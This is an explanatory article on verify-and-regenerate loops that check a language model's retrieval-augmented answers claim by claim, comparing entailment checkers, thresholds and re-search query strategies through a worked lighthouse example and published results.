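# Verify-and-regenerate loops for correcting unsupported language-model answers

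## What the loop does and what it is compared with

A verify-and-regenerate loop is a procedure for correcting a language model's answers against documents. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. The model first drafts an answer from passages found by a search. A checker (a second model, or the same one with different instructions) then tests each statement in the draft against those passages. When a statement fails, the system runs a new search for that statement, rewrites the answer using the results, and can then repeat the cycle.

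The loop builds on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the usual way to make a language model answer from a body of documents as well as from what it learned in training. A retriever ranks the passages in a collection by how well they match the user's question and adds the best few to the model's input. The model then writes its answer. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more elaborate retrieval systems, summarizes the standard version as "retrieve once, then generate". If the first search misses something, no later step can retrieve it. The baseline for judging the loop is single-pass generation, which consists of one retrieval and one generation with no check afterwards.

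### How an unsupported claim gets through

Suppose someone asks about an imaginary lighthouse at Carrow Head: how old is it, and can visitors go up? The retriever returns two passages. One, from a county heritage register, gives 1871 as the year of construction and 31 metres as the height. The other, from a local newspaper, mentions that the light now runs automatically and that the tower opens to visitors from May to September. The model writes:

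> The Carrow Head lighthouse dates from 1871. It stands 31 metres tall. The light became automatic in 1986. Visitors can climb the tower from May to September.

Each sentence makes one claim, and the passages support three of them. The year 1986 appears in neither passage. The newspaper item mentions the automation without a date, and the model added a plausible one. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes this kind of leftover error, an unsupported date, figure or causal link in an otherwise good answer. Readers are unlikely to spot it because the unsupported sentence reads as smoothly as the others.

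Retrieval gives the model better material but doesn't ensure that it uses only that material. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier findings that retrieval-augmented models add information from outside the retrieved documents, ignore the documents altogether, or contradict them. Adding a citation doesn't guarantee that the cited passage supports the answer. In *Cited but Unused* (2026), researchers altered the retrieved passages so that none contained the value a model remembered from training. In 35 cases the model gave the remembered value anyway and cited a passage that did not contain it.

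### One round, step by step

Single-pass generation would give the visitor the lighthouse answer unchanged. The loop first splits the draft into claims, each a factual statement that makes sense alone. The sentences here are almost claims already, but the "it" in "It stands 31 metres tall" has to become "the Carrow Head lighthouse" because the checker reads each claim separately. The checker then compares each claim with the evidence, meaning the retrieved passages. The claims about age, height and opening season pass, but the claim about 1986 fails and the checker flags it.

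The claim-specific search then uses a query based on the flagged claim, such as "Carrow Head lighthouse year light became automatic". Repeating the visitor's question would probably return the same two passages, and neither has the date. The new query finds a third passage, a page of lighthouse-service history which states that the last keepers left Carrow Head in 1994, when the light became automatic. The model changes 1986 to 1994 in the draft and leaves everything else alone. Because a rewrite can introduce errors, the checker runs again, this time with all three passages as evidence. All four claims pass, and the visitor gets the answer.

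The checker tests for entailment. Evidence entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the evidence is true. Researchers call the automated version of this test natural language inference (NLI). Gao and colleagues gave human judges a less formal version, which asks whether an ordinary listener would agree that the claim holds "according to" the sources.

The evidence may entail the claim, contradict it, or not address it. The labels for these outcomes vary. *SURE-RAG* (2026) traces them to FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark with the labels supported, refuted and not enough information, while the instructions to the model in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) use supported, contradicted and unaddressed. A claim is unsupported in either of the last two cases, but the remedies differ. Evidence that contradicts the claim also contains the correct value. If the evidence does not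 address the claim, rereading it can only justify cutting the claim or making it vaguer. The evidence did not address the 1986 claim at first, and contradicted it only once the new search brought in the page with 1994.

Splitting matters because a sentence can be partly supported. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model's sentence recommending that a patient hear about low-dose aspirin, 81 mg daily, "started from 12 weeks' gestation". The quotation attached to it covers the advice and the dose but not the starting week. A checker that gives one verdict for the whole sentence must either accept the unsupported starting week or reject the supported advice and dose along with it.

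### Supported and true

An entailment check compares an answer only with documents, so it can pass a false claim when the documents are wrong. If the heritage register misprints the height of the Carrow Head tower as 31 metres and the tower is really 37 metres tall, the claim of 31 metres passes every check. Zhang and colleagues note the same hazard in medicine, where a claim can match a guideline that has gone out of date. Gao and colleagues avoid the word "fact-checking" for their own work for this reason.

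An unsupported claim can be true, too. If the model had happened to write 1994 in its first draft, the two original passages would still have lacked the date, and the checker would have correctly flagged a true statement as unsupported. Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, measured how often this happens in a small experiment. Across 64 cases in which a language model with a lookup tool needed evidence, an automatic rule caught 21 claims that the model had made without it. Ten were wrong, and the other 11 were correct by accident. When given the evidence, the model corrected all ten and kept all 11. A system that deleted unsupported claims would have removed the 11 correct answers along with the ten wrong ones, so a drop in unsupported claims doesn't mean an equal drop in errors.

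### When the system searches again

Many published systems check an answer and then correct it. The differences that matter here are whether they search for new evidence and what triggers the search.

Some systems repair an answer using only the passages already retrieved. The system in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* removes an unsupported claim, replaces it with source text, or rewrites it. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) reuses the retrieved documents whenever it judges them sufficient. It keeps the reasoning steps before the error and has the model redo the rest. In the Carrow Head example, such a system could cut the year or use the newspaper's wording that the light "now runs automatically", but it could not supply the date 1994, which is not in the retrieved passages.

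Other systems, such as the early search-and-revise system RARR, search on every claim, regardless of any check. RARR would find 1994, but it would also search for the age, the height and the opening season, which the first two passages had already settled. *RAC* (2024) reports that when a draft already comes from retrieval-augmented generation, many of its statements need no correction, and correcting them all introduces new errors. RAC therefore verifies the statements first and corrects only those that fail.

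In the strict form of the loop, the system searches only after a check fails. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Joseph, 2025) describes the simplest version, CoVe-RAG+, which is designed for engineering documents. It turns each claim into a question, answers the question from the documents it already has, scores its confidence in the answer, and retrieves more documents only if the score falls below a threshold. *Effective Large Language Model Adaptation for Improved Grounding and Citation Generation* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier system, AGREE, which trains the model to mark its own unsupported sentences as it writes. Those sentences become the next query, and the model then writes the whole answer again. *RH-RAG* (Singh, 2026) uses the loop for long reports on confidential material.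 A checker labels each claim supported, unsupported or contradicted, the system turns the failed claims into queries, and a reviser changes only the faulty sentences. This process runs for at most three rounds.

Real systems do not follow these distinctions strictly. When AGREE finds no unsupported claims, it still searches on the user's question to make the answer more complete. RH-RAG retrieves five passages for every claim before checking it, then searches again for the claims that fail. It also starts repairs only when fewer than 80% of the claims in a section pass. The lighthouse answer, with three of its four claims passing, would be repaired, but a fifth, supported claim would bring it to 80% and leave the wrong date uncorrected. When such a system beats single-pass generation, some of the gain may come from retrieving more passages rather than from correcting the claims that failed.

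### The measures

Five measures are common in work on these systems. The table applies them to the lighthouse answer, assuming that each sentence has one citation and that the retrieved passages are the reference source.

| Measure | What it counts | First draft | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of unsupported claims | Claims that the evidence does not entail, out of all claims | 25% | 0% |
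| Citation recall | Sentences that their cited passages support, out of all sentences | 75% | 100% |
| Citation precision | Citations that support their sentence, out of all citations | 75% | 100% |
| FActScore | Atomic facts that a reference source supports, out of all atomic facts | 75% | 100% |
| Text preserved | Original wording that survives the repair | n/a | 99% |

Studies measure support in different ways, and some of these differences affect the scores. The annual TREC evaluation grades each sentence as having full, partial or no support and uses weighted forms of citation recall and precision, according to *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026). The FActScore variant of Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues (2026), in *CanLegalRAGBench*, counts a claim as supported if at least one item of evidence entails it. A claim that draws on two passages, such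 as "the 1871 tower opens in May", can fail that test even though the passages together entail it. Ye and colleagues avoid this problem by joining all the passages cited for a sentence before testing it.

Text preserved measures how much of the original answer a repair keeps, and is used to catch bad repairs. Gao and colleagues divide the number of single-character edits by the length of the original and subtract the result from one, with a minimum score of zero. In a 157-character answer, changing 1986 to 1994 takes two edits and scores 0.99. Deleting the whole sentence also leaves no unsupported claims, but scores 0.77. Gao and colleagues point out that without such a measure, an editor could reach perfect support by replacing the answer with a retrieved document.

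### How much single-pass generation leaves unsupported

Zhang and colleagues gave 14 models the same 222 synthetic clinical questions and the same guideline sections, retrieved once from four heart and diabetes guidelines. The guideline text fully supported 92.7% of GPT-5.4's claims, 92.2% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's and 85.1% of Claude Opus 5's. Roughly 7 to 15% of these three models' claims were therefore not shown to be fully supported.

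The researchers generated the questions from the guidelines, so the answers were there to find, and they call this close to a best case for the models. The remainder, however, overstates the failures. Each model had to attach word-for-word quotations to its claims, and a language-model judge searched the full sections again only when the quotations supported part of a claim. A claim with no usable quotation therefore counted as a failure without a second search. This hardly affects the figures for the large models, since 98% or more of their claims had a quotation, but it makes the figures for the weakest small models nearly useless as a baseline.

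Law gives a lower rate per claim and a less comfortable one per answer. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested GPT-5 with two retrievers on questions about the EU's data protection regulation and a French-language civil code. Between 1.2% and 5.6% of its claims were unsupported. But an answer contains many claims, and between 8% and 36% of answers had at least one bad one. On 142 questions that a legal expert wrote separately, the share of unsupported claims rose to between 5.9% and 11.8%. (The study also has a "strict" rate for contradicted claims alone. In several settings it is higher than the overall rate, which is impossible for a subset, so it is safer to ignore it.)

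Zhao and colleagues found far more unsupported claims in Canadian case law. Even when they restricted retrieval to the correct documents, 20 to 25% of claims by Gemini 2.5 Flash and two smaller open models lacked support. They then read 25 of the unsupported claims from the best of the three models and judged 58% to be real hallucinations; the rest were valid background or concluding remarks that the documents did not contain. Hallucination rates were higher still in *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of deliberately difficult multi-turn questions, where Claude Opus 4.5 reached 30.2% and GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning 38.2%, both with web search on. Those are not single-pass figures, but they are a reason not to assume the clinical rate holds for other tasks.

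The choice of checker can affect results as much as the task does. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search feature, ran two checkers over the same 2,000 claims. MiniCheck, an automatic support checker, flagged 28.8% as unsupported and a language-model judge flagged 11.0%, but only 8.7% were flagged by both. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), two human annotators judged 78 and 82 of 100 sampled claims to be supported, while the automatic scorer had initially accepted 32. That scorer had rated the wiki's claims as supported about twice as often as those from single-round retrieval. With the corrected scorer, single-round retrieval had the higher rate, and the human sample showed no clear difference.

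## Checking each claim against the evidence

The entailment check takes an answer and a set of passages and returns a verdict on each claim. The system splits the answer into claims, makes each claim understandable on its own, chooses passages to compare it with, computes a score and applies a threshold. Published systems differ at each step, which is partly why two checkers can return such different counts for the same answers.

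### Splitting the answer into claims

Sentences are the easiest unit to check, and both Gao and colleagues and Ye and colleagues score answers sentence by sentence, but a single verdict then covers everything in the sentence. *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) instead splits biomedical answers into triples of subject, predicate and object, such as "Ibuprofen", "may cause", "GI bleeding". GPT-4.1 split a set of answers this way, and the researchers trained smaller models to imitate it. Those models extract between 3.3 and 5.3 claims per answer on average. The choice of splitter affects the results, because one bad claim is 33% of an answer split into three claims but 20% of the same answer split into five.

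The rule-based splitter in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a study from Leiden University, sometimes leaves two facts in one claim. One answer contained the sentence "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source supported the prison term but not the date. The splitter treated the sentence as one claim, and the checker gave the whole claim a support score of 0.00.

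Ji and colleagues found that the most common extraction error was splitting claims too finely, which they consider benign. This error is less clearly benign in a loop. If a splitter shortens "Visitors can climb the tower from May to September" to "Visitors can climb the tower", no later step will check whether the months are correct.

A claim loses context when it stands alone, so before scoring each sentence, Gao and colleagues rewrite it to include the context it needs from the rest of the text. Their human judges see the surrounding sentences instead.

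### From passages to a score

The system next chooses which passages to compare with each claim. The Leiden checker uses the whole source document. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) instead uses the five sentences that best match the claim. For 94% of the scientific claims used for tuning, those five included at least one sentence that people had marked as evidence, so the checker received none of the marked evidence for the other 6%.

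An NLI model takes a passage and a claim and returns three probabilities: that the passage entails the claim, that it contradicts the claim, and that it does neither (the "neutral" outcome). Gao and colleagues turn the entailment probabilities into a score for the whole answer:

> Attribution score = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ NLI(eⱼ, sᵢ)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the sentences of the answer, the eⱼ are the pieces of evidence, and NLI(e, s) is the probability that e entails s. Each sentence gets the score of its single best piece of evidence, and the attribution score is the average over sentences. Ye and colleagues use a different rule for their system, AGREE:

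> Grounding score = (1/n) Σᵢ φ(concat(Eᵢ), sᵢ)

Eᵢ is the set of passages that sentence i cites, concat joins them into one text, and φ is the NLI model. The two formulas agree when one passage is enough to support a claim and differ when the claim needs two.

Suppose the lighthouse answer had merged two facts into "Visitors can climb the 31-metre tower from May to September." The heritage register gives the height and the newspaper gives the season, but neither source gives both. The table uses made-up scores to show the arithmetic.

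| Claim about Carrow Head | Register alone | Newspaper alone | Higher of the two | Cited passages joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lighthouse dates from 1871 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| The light became automatic in 1986 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Visitors can climb the 31-metre tower from May to September | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.96 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the maximum rule wrongly flags the third claim as unsupported. The attribution score is (0.98 + 0.10 + 0.40) / 3, or 0.49. The grounding score is 0.68, close to the true share of supported claims, which is two in three.

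Joining passages helps only if the answer cites both. When Ye and colleagues build AGREE's training data, they link each sentence to at most one passage, the one with the highest entailment score, and mark the sentence unsupported if that score is too low. A sentence that needs two passages would therefore be marked unsupported, even though the scoring formula could have scored it against both passages together.

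Other rules combine the separate scores. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues weight each sentence's probabilities by how well the sentence matches the claim, add them up, and compare total entailment with total contradiction. On 166 claims used for tuning, this rule had a macro-F1 of 0.72, against 0.65 for the maximum rule and 0.57 for using only the best-matching sentence. Macro-F1 combines precision (how often an assigned label is correct) with recall and averages over the labels.

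On the full test of 2,035 claims, the same rule identified only 47 of the 1,025 claims that the evidence did not settle, because it leaves the neutral probability out of its comparison. For one such claim, neutral held 97% of the weighted probability, and the remaining 3% split about 55 to 45 in favor of entailment. Entailment's share exceeded the threshold of 0.52, so the verdict was "Support". The tuning set contained no claims of this kind, so tuning could not have exposed the problem. This failure is serious for a loop because the invented 1986 date was a claim of this kind, with no year given in the passages.

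Dixit and Pandey (2026), in *R2VC*, use a more elaborate score. Their system judges claims against Wikipedia by writing 16 candidate verdicts, each with a reason and citations, and ranking them:

> Verifier score = 0.6 × entailment + 0.2 × coverage − 0.3 × max(0, contradiction − entailment) + 0.1 × label agreement + 0.1 × citation match − 0.1 × (1 − citation validity)

The entailment and contradiction scores are each the highest value across the passages, and coverage is the mean of the six highest entailment values. Label agreement measures whether the candidate's verdict matches the NLI model's. Citation match measures whether the candidate cites the passages with the most entailment, and citation validity measures how much the words and numbers in the claim and passage overlap. Without choosing among candidates this way, accuracy on FEVER falls from 84.7% to 76.2%.

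Dixit and Pandey include the coverage term to capture support spread over several passages, but it doesn't help the lighthouse claim, because a mean of six values is never higher than the largest of them. The published threshold is also a problem, because the system changes any verdict that scores below 0.55 to "uncertain". A claim that the evidence flatly contradicts has an entailment near zero and scores about −0.1 at best, so the system could never mark it as false. That would make the reported macro-F1 of 85.7% over three labels impossible, so the results probably come from runs without the threshold.

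### Thresholds and the Leiden validation

A general language model can do the same job if its instructions ask whether the source supports the claim. The Leiden checker, a version of Qwen-2.5 with 32 billion parameters, works like this. The researchers do not use the word it produces. They read the probabilities that the model assigns to the two possible answers:

> P(support) = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

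If the model puts 60% on "Yes", 20% on "No" and the rest on other words, the score is 0.75. The system keeps claims that score 0.50 or more and flags the others. The formula needs the model's token probabilities, which some providers withhold. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef (2026) requested these probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but the service rejected the request.

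*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* includes an unusually thorough test of its own checker. The researchers used RAGTruth, a benchmark in which people marked the unsupported words in answers from several models. They matched 6,921 of 7,926 claims to positions in the original answers and counted a matched claim as unsupported if it overlapped any marked words, which gave 1,206 unsupported claims. The table gives the results at three thresholds, with false-alarm rates calculated from the published counts.

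| Threshold | Claims flagged | Precision | Detection recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,050 | 0.464 | 0.789 | 19% |
| 0.50 | 2,584 | 0.401 | 0.858 | 27% |
| 0.90 | 3,315 | 0.331 | 0.910 | 39% |

At the system's threshold of 0.50, the checker caught 1,035 unsupported claims and missed 171. It also flagged 1,549 of the 5,715 supported claims (about 27%), so about 60% of its flags were false alarms. The checker ranks claims better than these figures suggest. Its area under the curve is 0.881, which means that a randomly chosen unsupported claim has a lower support score than a randomly chosen supported one about 88% of the time.

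Raising the support-score threshold from 0.10 to 0.90 increases recall by only 12 percentage points and doubles false alarms. Even at 0.90, 108 unsupported claims still pass.

These claims came from answers that a separate detector had already flagged as faulty. It flagged 916 of 2,700 answers, and people marked errors in 740 of those. As a result, 17% of the claims in the test were unsupported. If only 5% were unsupported and the checker's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, 1,000 claims would produce about 43 correct flags and 257 false alarms, so only one flag in seven would be correct. The rates might differ on cleaner answers, and some of the false alarms may be real errors that the annotators missed. Even so, the precision in this test is unlikely to hold for ordinary answers.

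The same threshold also flagged a larger share of claims in answers to questions (49.6%) than in summaries (34.3%). The median support score was 0.56 for question answering and 0.97 for summaries. The researchers suggest a separate threshold for each task but did not test this.

A verifier's score can understate the chance that a claim is supported. For example, do Rosario and Atef tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability and no text. Of the claims to which Jev gave about a 5% chance of being supported, people had labelled 29% as supported. A loop that treats such claims as almost certainly wrong will sometimes search for evidence it already has.

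### Which model does the checking

The checker can be a small NLI model, a model trained specifically for this job, or a large general model acting as a judge. The usual yardstick is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of eleven datasets in which people labelled claims as supported or unsupported by a document. Its measure is balanced accuracy, for which *HalluGuard* (2025) gives the standard formula. In the terms used here it is:

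> Balanced accuracy = ½ (share of supported claims kept + share of unsupported claims flagged)

Guessing scores 50%, however many claims of each kind there are. In October 2025, *HalluGuard* listed the general model Qwen3-32B at an average of 77.6%. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the top score on the public leaderboard was 79.5% by mid-November 2026. Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max led, followed by models from Cloudflare, Perplexity, TypeSafe and Liquid AI, all within about one point. Hobbs and Hinson's own commercial product, which combines three models, also scored 79.5%. They give that score a margin of about one point either way, so the order of the top models means little.

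The five leaders are all "decision models", a type that several companies released in 2026. They choose from a fixed list of answers and give a probability for each, without writing text. MiniCheck, a small checker trained on synthetic examples, had already matched GPT-4 at this task in 2024.

Checkers with the best average scores still do poorly on some datasets. On ExpertQA, one of the eleven, they score between 59% and 61%, not far above guessing. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025) found similarly uneven results for earlier checkers, some of which barely beat chance on some datasets. It also warns that a checker trained on the mistakes of particular language models may do worse on the mistakes of later models.

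Small NLI models have the most uneven record. In the test by Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues, a DeBERTa model reached a macro-F1 of 0.32, while general models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached between 0.64 (Mistral) and 0.79 (Qwen3). Much of that gap comes from the rule that left out neutral probabilities. The evidence supported or contradicted every one of the 448 claims from SciFact, the smaller of the test's two datasets. On those claims, the DeBERTa model was right 74% of the time and the general models 70 to 78%. *An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation* (Rashno and Zulkernine, 2026) compared a larger DeBERTa model with a prompted general model on 56 claims about speakers' emotions. Each agreed with human labels 84% of the time, and the researchers chose the NLI model because it saved a call to the general one. With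 only 56 claims, either figure could be off by about ten points.

Using a bigger model as the judge doesn't guarantee reliable checking. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) made answers progressively less accurate and tested whether each method's scores fell accordingly. Language models used alone as judges generally tracked the changes less well than the other methods, which included combining a language model with NLI. The study used six open models, so the result may not extend to the largest commercial ones.

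### Equal scores, different errors

In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested five decision models and OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Sol on the same 2,675 answers from RAGTruth. Perplexity's Decider, TypeSafe's Jev and GPT-6 Sol were within 0.2 points of each other in balanced accuracy, but they made very different errors. The table also includes Do Rosario and Atef's comparison of Jev with GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact, and the Leiden checker at its threshold of 0.50. Some of the rates are calculated from the published counts.

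| Checker | Test | Detection recall | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider | 2,675 whole answers | 68.5% | 3.2% | 82.7% |
| Jev | 2,675 whole answers | 79.4% | 14.4% | 82.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2,675 whole answers | 94.1% | 28.8% | 82.7% |
| Jev | 495 claims | 76.8% | 18.2% | 79.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 495 claims | 85.9% | 26.6% | 79.6% |
| Leiden checker | 6,921 claims | 85.8% | 27.1% | 79.4% |

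A loop that checks answers with Decider would miss nearly a third of the faulty ones but hardly ever repair a good one. With GPT-6 Sol, the loop would catch almost all the faulty answers but needlessly repair more than a quarter of the good ones. The two have equal balanced accuracy. Which is better depends on how much harm missed errors and needless repairs do.

Do Rosario and Atef reach the same conclusion using a statistical test. Jev and GPT-6 Astra differed in average accuracy by 0.6 points, less than the 0.8 points by which Jev's score changed between two runs. But Jev accepted 23.2% of unsupported claims and GPT-6 Astra 14.1%, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Letting GPT-6 Astra reason for longer changed almost nothing.

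The whole-answer results also suggest that splitting answers into single claims helps. Cloudflare's Clef scored 68.2% on whole RAGTruth answers in the study by Liu and colleagues, while the public leaderboard lists it at 87.3% on single claims from the same benchmark. Jev and Decider also do better on single claims, by four to six points. Versions, prompts and samples may differ, so splitting may not explain the whole gap. Hobbs and Hinson offer more direct evidence from news summaries several sentences long. One of their three models, judging each summary whole, caught 21 of 57 unsupported summaries, and the combined system caught 33. In more than half of the cases that only the combined system got right, it succeeded because it read the summary one sentence at a time and so isolated a single wrong detail.

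### Combining checkers

If checkers make different errors, a second one might catch what the first one misses, but the gains so far are modest. Liu and colleagues used a second decision model to check the answers on which the best one had the lowest confidence, and balanced accuracy on RAGTruth rose from 82.7% to 84.6%. Hobbs and Hinson's system uses three models and counts evidence against a claim only when two of them agree. On a sample of 2,992 claims, it kept 82.5% of supported claims and caught 77.5% of unsupported ones. The strictest of the three models alone kept 79.7% and caught 79.5%.

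A stricter rule can introduce more errors than it corrects. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues accepted a verdict of "Support" or "Contradict" only when the small NLI model and a general model agreed, and otherwise recorded that there was not enough evidence. With Qwen3 as the general model, the rule corrected 11 wrong verdicts and overturned 133 correct ones. In a loop, each overturned verdict on a supported claim would trigger a needless search. Checkers also make many of the same mistakes. Jev and GPT-6 Astra were both wrong on 66 of the 495 claims, about three times as many as expected if their errors were independent.

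Ji and colleagues add a second check against a knowledge graph, a database of known relations between drugs, diseases and side effects. This goes beyond entailment, towards testing whether a claim is true. Their example is the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. The retrieved passages did not mention Reye's syndrome, a dangerous reaction, and the text checker gave the claim a 0.93 probability of support. The graph score was 0.05. The system combines the two scores only when the text score is above 0.7 and the graph score is below 0.3. Here the combined score was 0.18, so the system rejected the claim.

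The graph has to be reasonably complete, however. A graph that covered 63% of the relevant pairs of terms raised the share of claims labelled as contradicted from 29.2% to 34.2%, largely through false alarms, while one that covered 94% lowered it to 25.2%. It is harder to say how much accuracy improves. Ji and colleagues report that, on the claims where the combined and text-only verdicts differed, people agreed with the combined verdict 69.8% of the time and with the text-only verdict 63.4% of the time. Only one of two differing yes-or-no verdicts can be right, so these percentages should add up to 100, but they add up to 133.2.

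### Numbers, paraphrases and unreadable verdicts

A program can catch some wrong numbers with a simple rule that compares the figures in a claim with those in the source. Hobbs and Hinson added such a rule to their system. Over 29,320 claims, it caught 29 unsupported ones and wrongly rejected 107 supported ones. Because the test contained far more supported claims, each figure is about 0.5% of its group, so the gain and the loss roughly cancel out. The rule can reject a claim that only rounds a figure or changes its units, and it misses a correct figure attached to the wrong thing. In the news summaries, one of their models missed wrong times and quantities, but it also missed an error that swapped two sides, which comparing numbers would not find.

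A checker can also reject a supported claim because it paraphrases the source. On claims from Wikipedia, Hobbs and Hinson's system kept only 71% of the supported ones, while one of its component models kept 88% on its own. AI agents reviewed a sample of the errors and attributed most of the system's own mistakes to strictness, such as rejecting a fair paraphrase or rejecting a claim over a trivial missing detail. The same component model also did worse on long sources, scoring 80.2% on documents of fewer than 200 words and 74.7% on those of 800 or more, though the mix of datasets also changes with length.

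Finally, a checker that writes text can return something the program cannot read, though this is now rare with good models. GPT-6 Astra gave a valid verdict on all 495 claims in Do Rosario and Atef's test, and the general model in Hobbs and Hinson's system failed on 13 of 2,992. Output limits can still cause the problem. A 256-token limit was enough for GPT-6 Astra's brief replies, but it would have cut off one reply with longer reasoning, which was 519 tokens (short pieces of text) long.

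The system needs a rule for verdicts it cannot read. Hobbs and Hinson count an unreadable verdict as "not supported", which risks a false alarm. Counting it as a pass is more dangerous, because a checker failure then looks the same as a finding that the answer is supported. The Leiden researchers trained ten versions of the detector that selects answers for repair, and two of them produced no usable output. The researchers inspected 20 examples from one of these two, and the output was empty every time.

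## Turning a failed claim into a new search

Once the checker flags a claim, the loop needs a query that will find evidence about it, because a search that finds nothing relevant doesn't improve the answer. Bronder took unsupported claims made by one model, Qwen3-32B, returned the model to the same saved state, and varied only what its lookup tool sent back. The model repaired every claim selected for the test when the tool returned evidence that settled the matter, and none when the response contained no information.

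### Why the user's question is a poor query

As in the lighthouse example, searching again with the user's question tends to return the same passages. The training data for AGREE, a system by Ye and colleagues, includes a clear example, a question asking whether Robert Wadlow could have seen the bald spot of Frankenstein's monster from above. Most of the question's words describe the monster, and the five retrieved passages cover the monster, two actors who played it, a comic-book character and some plastic model kits. None gives Wadlow's height. The model correctly wrote that he was 8 feet 11 inches tall, but it had no passage to cite. A search using that sentence would at least be about Wadlow.

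*Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) separates the effect of a better query from the effect of more searching. The paper's system, FLARE, writes an answer one sentence at a time and can search before each sentence. In one test it searched before every sentence, using either the previous sentence or a rough draft of the next one as the query. On questions that need facts from two Wikipedia articles, it answered 39.0% correctly when it searched with the previous sentence and 48.8% when it searched with the draft. A single search on the user's question gave 39.4%. The extra searches therefore helped only when the query was what the model was about to claim, which raised accuracy by more than nine points over a single search. The model was a version of GPT-3.5, so the scores themselves are out of date.

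### Searching with the claim itself

The simplest query is the flagged claim itself. AGREE uses whole sentences as queries. *Atomic Fact Decomposition Helps Attributed Question Answering* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes ARE, a system that splits an answer into clauses and the clauses into atomic facts, then sends each fact to Google and keeps the result that matches it best.

A claim only works as a search query if it names its subject. One answer gave the publication year of the first Hunger Games book, and ARE reduced this to "The first book was published in 2008." The search returned a page about a 2008 prize for first novels. The lighthouse sentence "The light became automatic in 1986" has the same problem, because without the words "Carrow Head" it could match any lighthouse automated that year.

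A query can also contain too many words. *AraStance* (2021), a collection of Arabic claims and related articles, reports that extra clauses and modifiers in some false claims severely restricted the search results. It uses five queries for each false claim, some of them cut down to the first verb phrase and the words before it, but only two for each true claim. *Fully Automated Fact Checking Using External Sources* (2017) reduces a claim to a query of five to ten words. It keeps nouns, verbs and adjectives, ranks them by how distinctive they are, and adds any names.

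If the first result is irrelevant, ARE rewrites the fact in fuller terms, for example changing "Tom Brady" to "Thomas Edward Patrick Brady Jr.", and searches again. Without this second search, ARE's attribution score (the average entailment score described earlier) fell by 2.4 to 6.1 points on four sets of questions. The paper gives the largest drop as 8.1 points, but that figure uses a full-system score of 0.690 instead of the 0.670 listed in the main results.

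The rewriting step can introduce a new error into the query, because it requires the model to supply more factual information from memory. ARE also sometimes searches again when it doesn't need to. In 50 cases that Yan and colleagues examined by hand, the checker had labelled the evidence irrelevant for 23.1% of the facts that needed editing, even though that evidence already included a passage with the correction.

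### Searching with questions

RARR, the search-and-revise system by Gao and colleagues, gives a language model six worked examples and has it write questions about every part of the answer. It does this three times and pools the questions, because one run may cover a point that another missed. For each question, it retrieves five web pages through Google. It then scores every four-sentence window on each page for relevance to the question and keeps the best one.

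The relevance score compares the window with the question, not the claim, so a passage that contradicts the draft can still rank first. One worked example starts from the claim that the nose switches between nostrils every 45 minutes during sleep. The question "How often do your nostrils switch?" leads to an article that gives the interval as about two hours.

At the end, RARR chooses up to five of these snippets to show the reader. It tries every combination and takes the one with the highest coverage:

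> Coverage = Σᵢ maxₑ relevance(qᵢ, e)

The qᵢ are the questions, and e is any snippet in the chosen set. Only the best snippet for each question counts, so a second snippet on the same point adds little. The same rule would suit a loop that has to fit evidence for several flagged claims into a limited space.

Later systems tie questions more closely to claims. The generator in *JointCQ* (2025) extracts each claim and writes its search query in the same step. Its instructions require short queries aimed at the claim, and allow the output "No query" when there is nothing to look up. *DailyReport* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, uses yes-or-no questions and records which ones depend on the answers to others. For example, to check the claim that the Carrow Head light became automatic in the year the harbour closed, a system would first have to find the year of the closure.

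Yan and colleagues compared four kinds of query before any editing took place. The table shows their attribution scores as percentages.

| Query | Natural Questions | StrategyQA | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's question plus the whole answer | 42.4 | 23.7 | 12.7 |
| Yes-or-no questions about the answer | 60.2 | 35.9 | 29.6 |
| RARR's questions | 59.3 | 30.2 | 30.5 |
| Atomic facts | 64.8 | 44.2 | 40.4 |

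Adding the whole answer to the question did worst everywhere, which is good evidence for searching on one point at a time. It is less certain that searching with facts works better than searching with questions, because the figures for facts appear to include ARE's second search. With editing but no second search, ARE scored 60.9 on Natural Questions, below RARR's 64.9 with editing. It still beat the better of the two question-based systems by 6.5 points on StrategyQA and 4.8 points on ExpertQA. The Natural Questions and StrategyQA tests used only 150 questions each.

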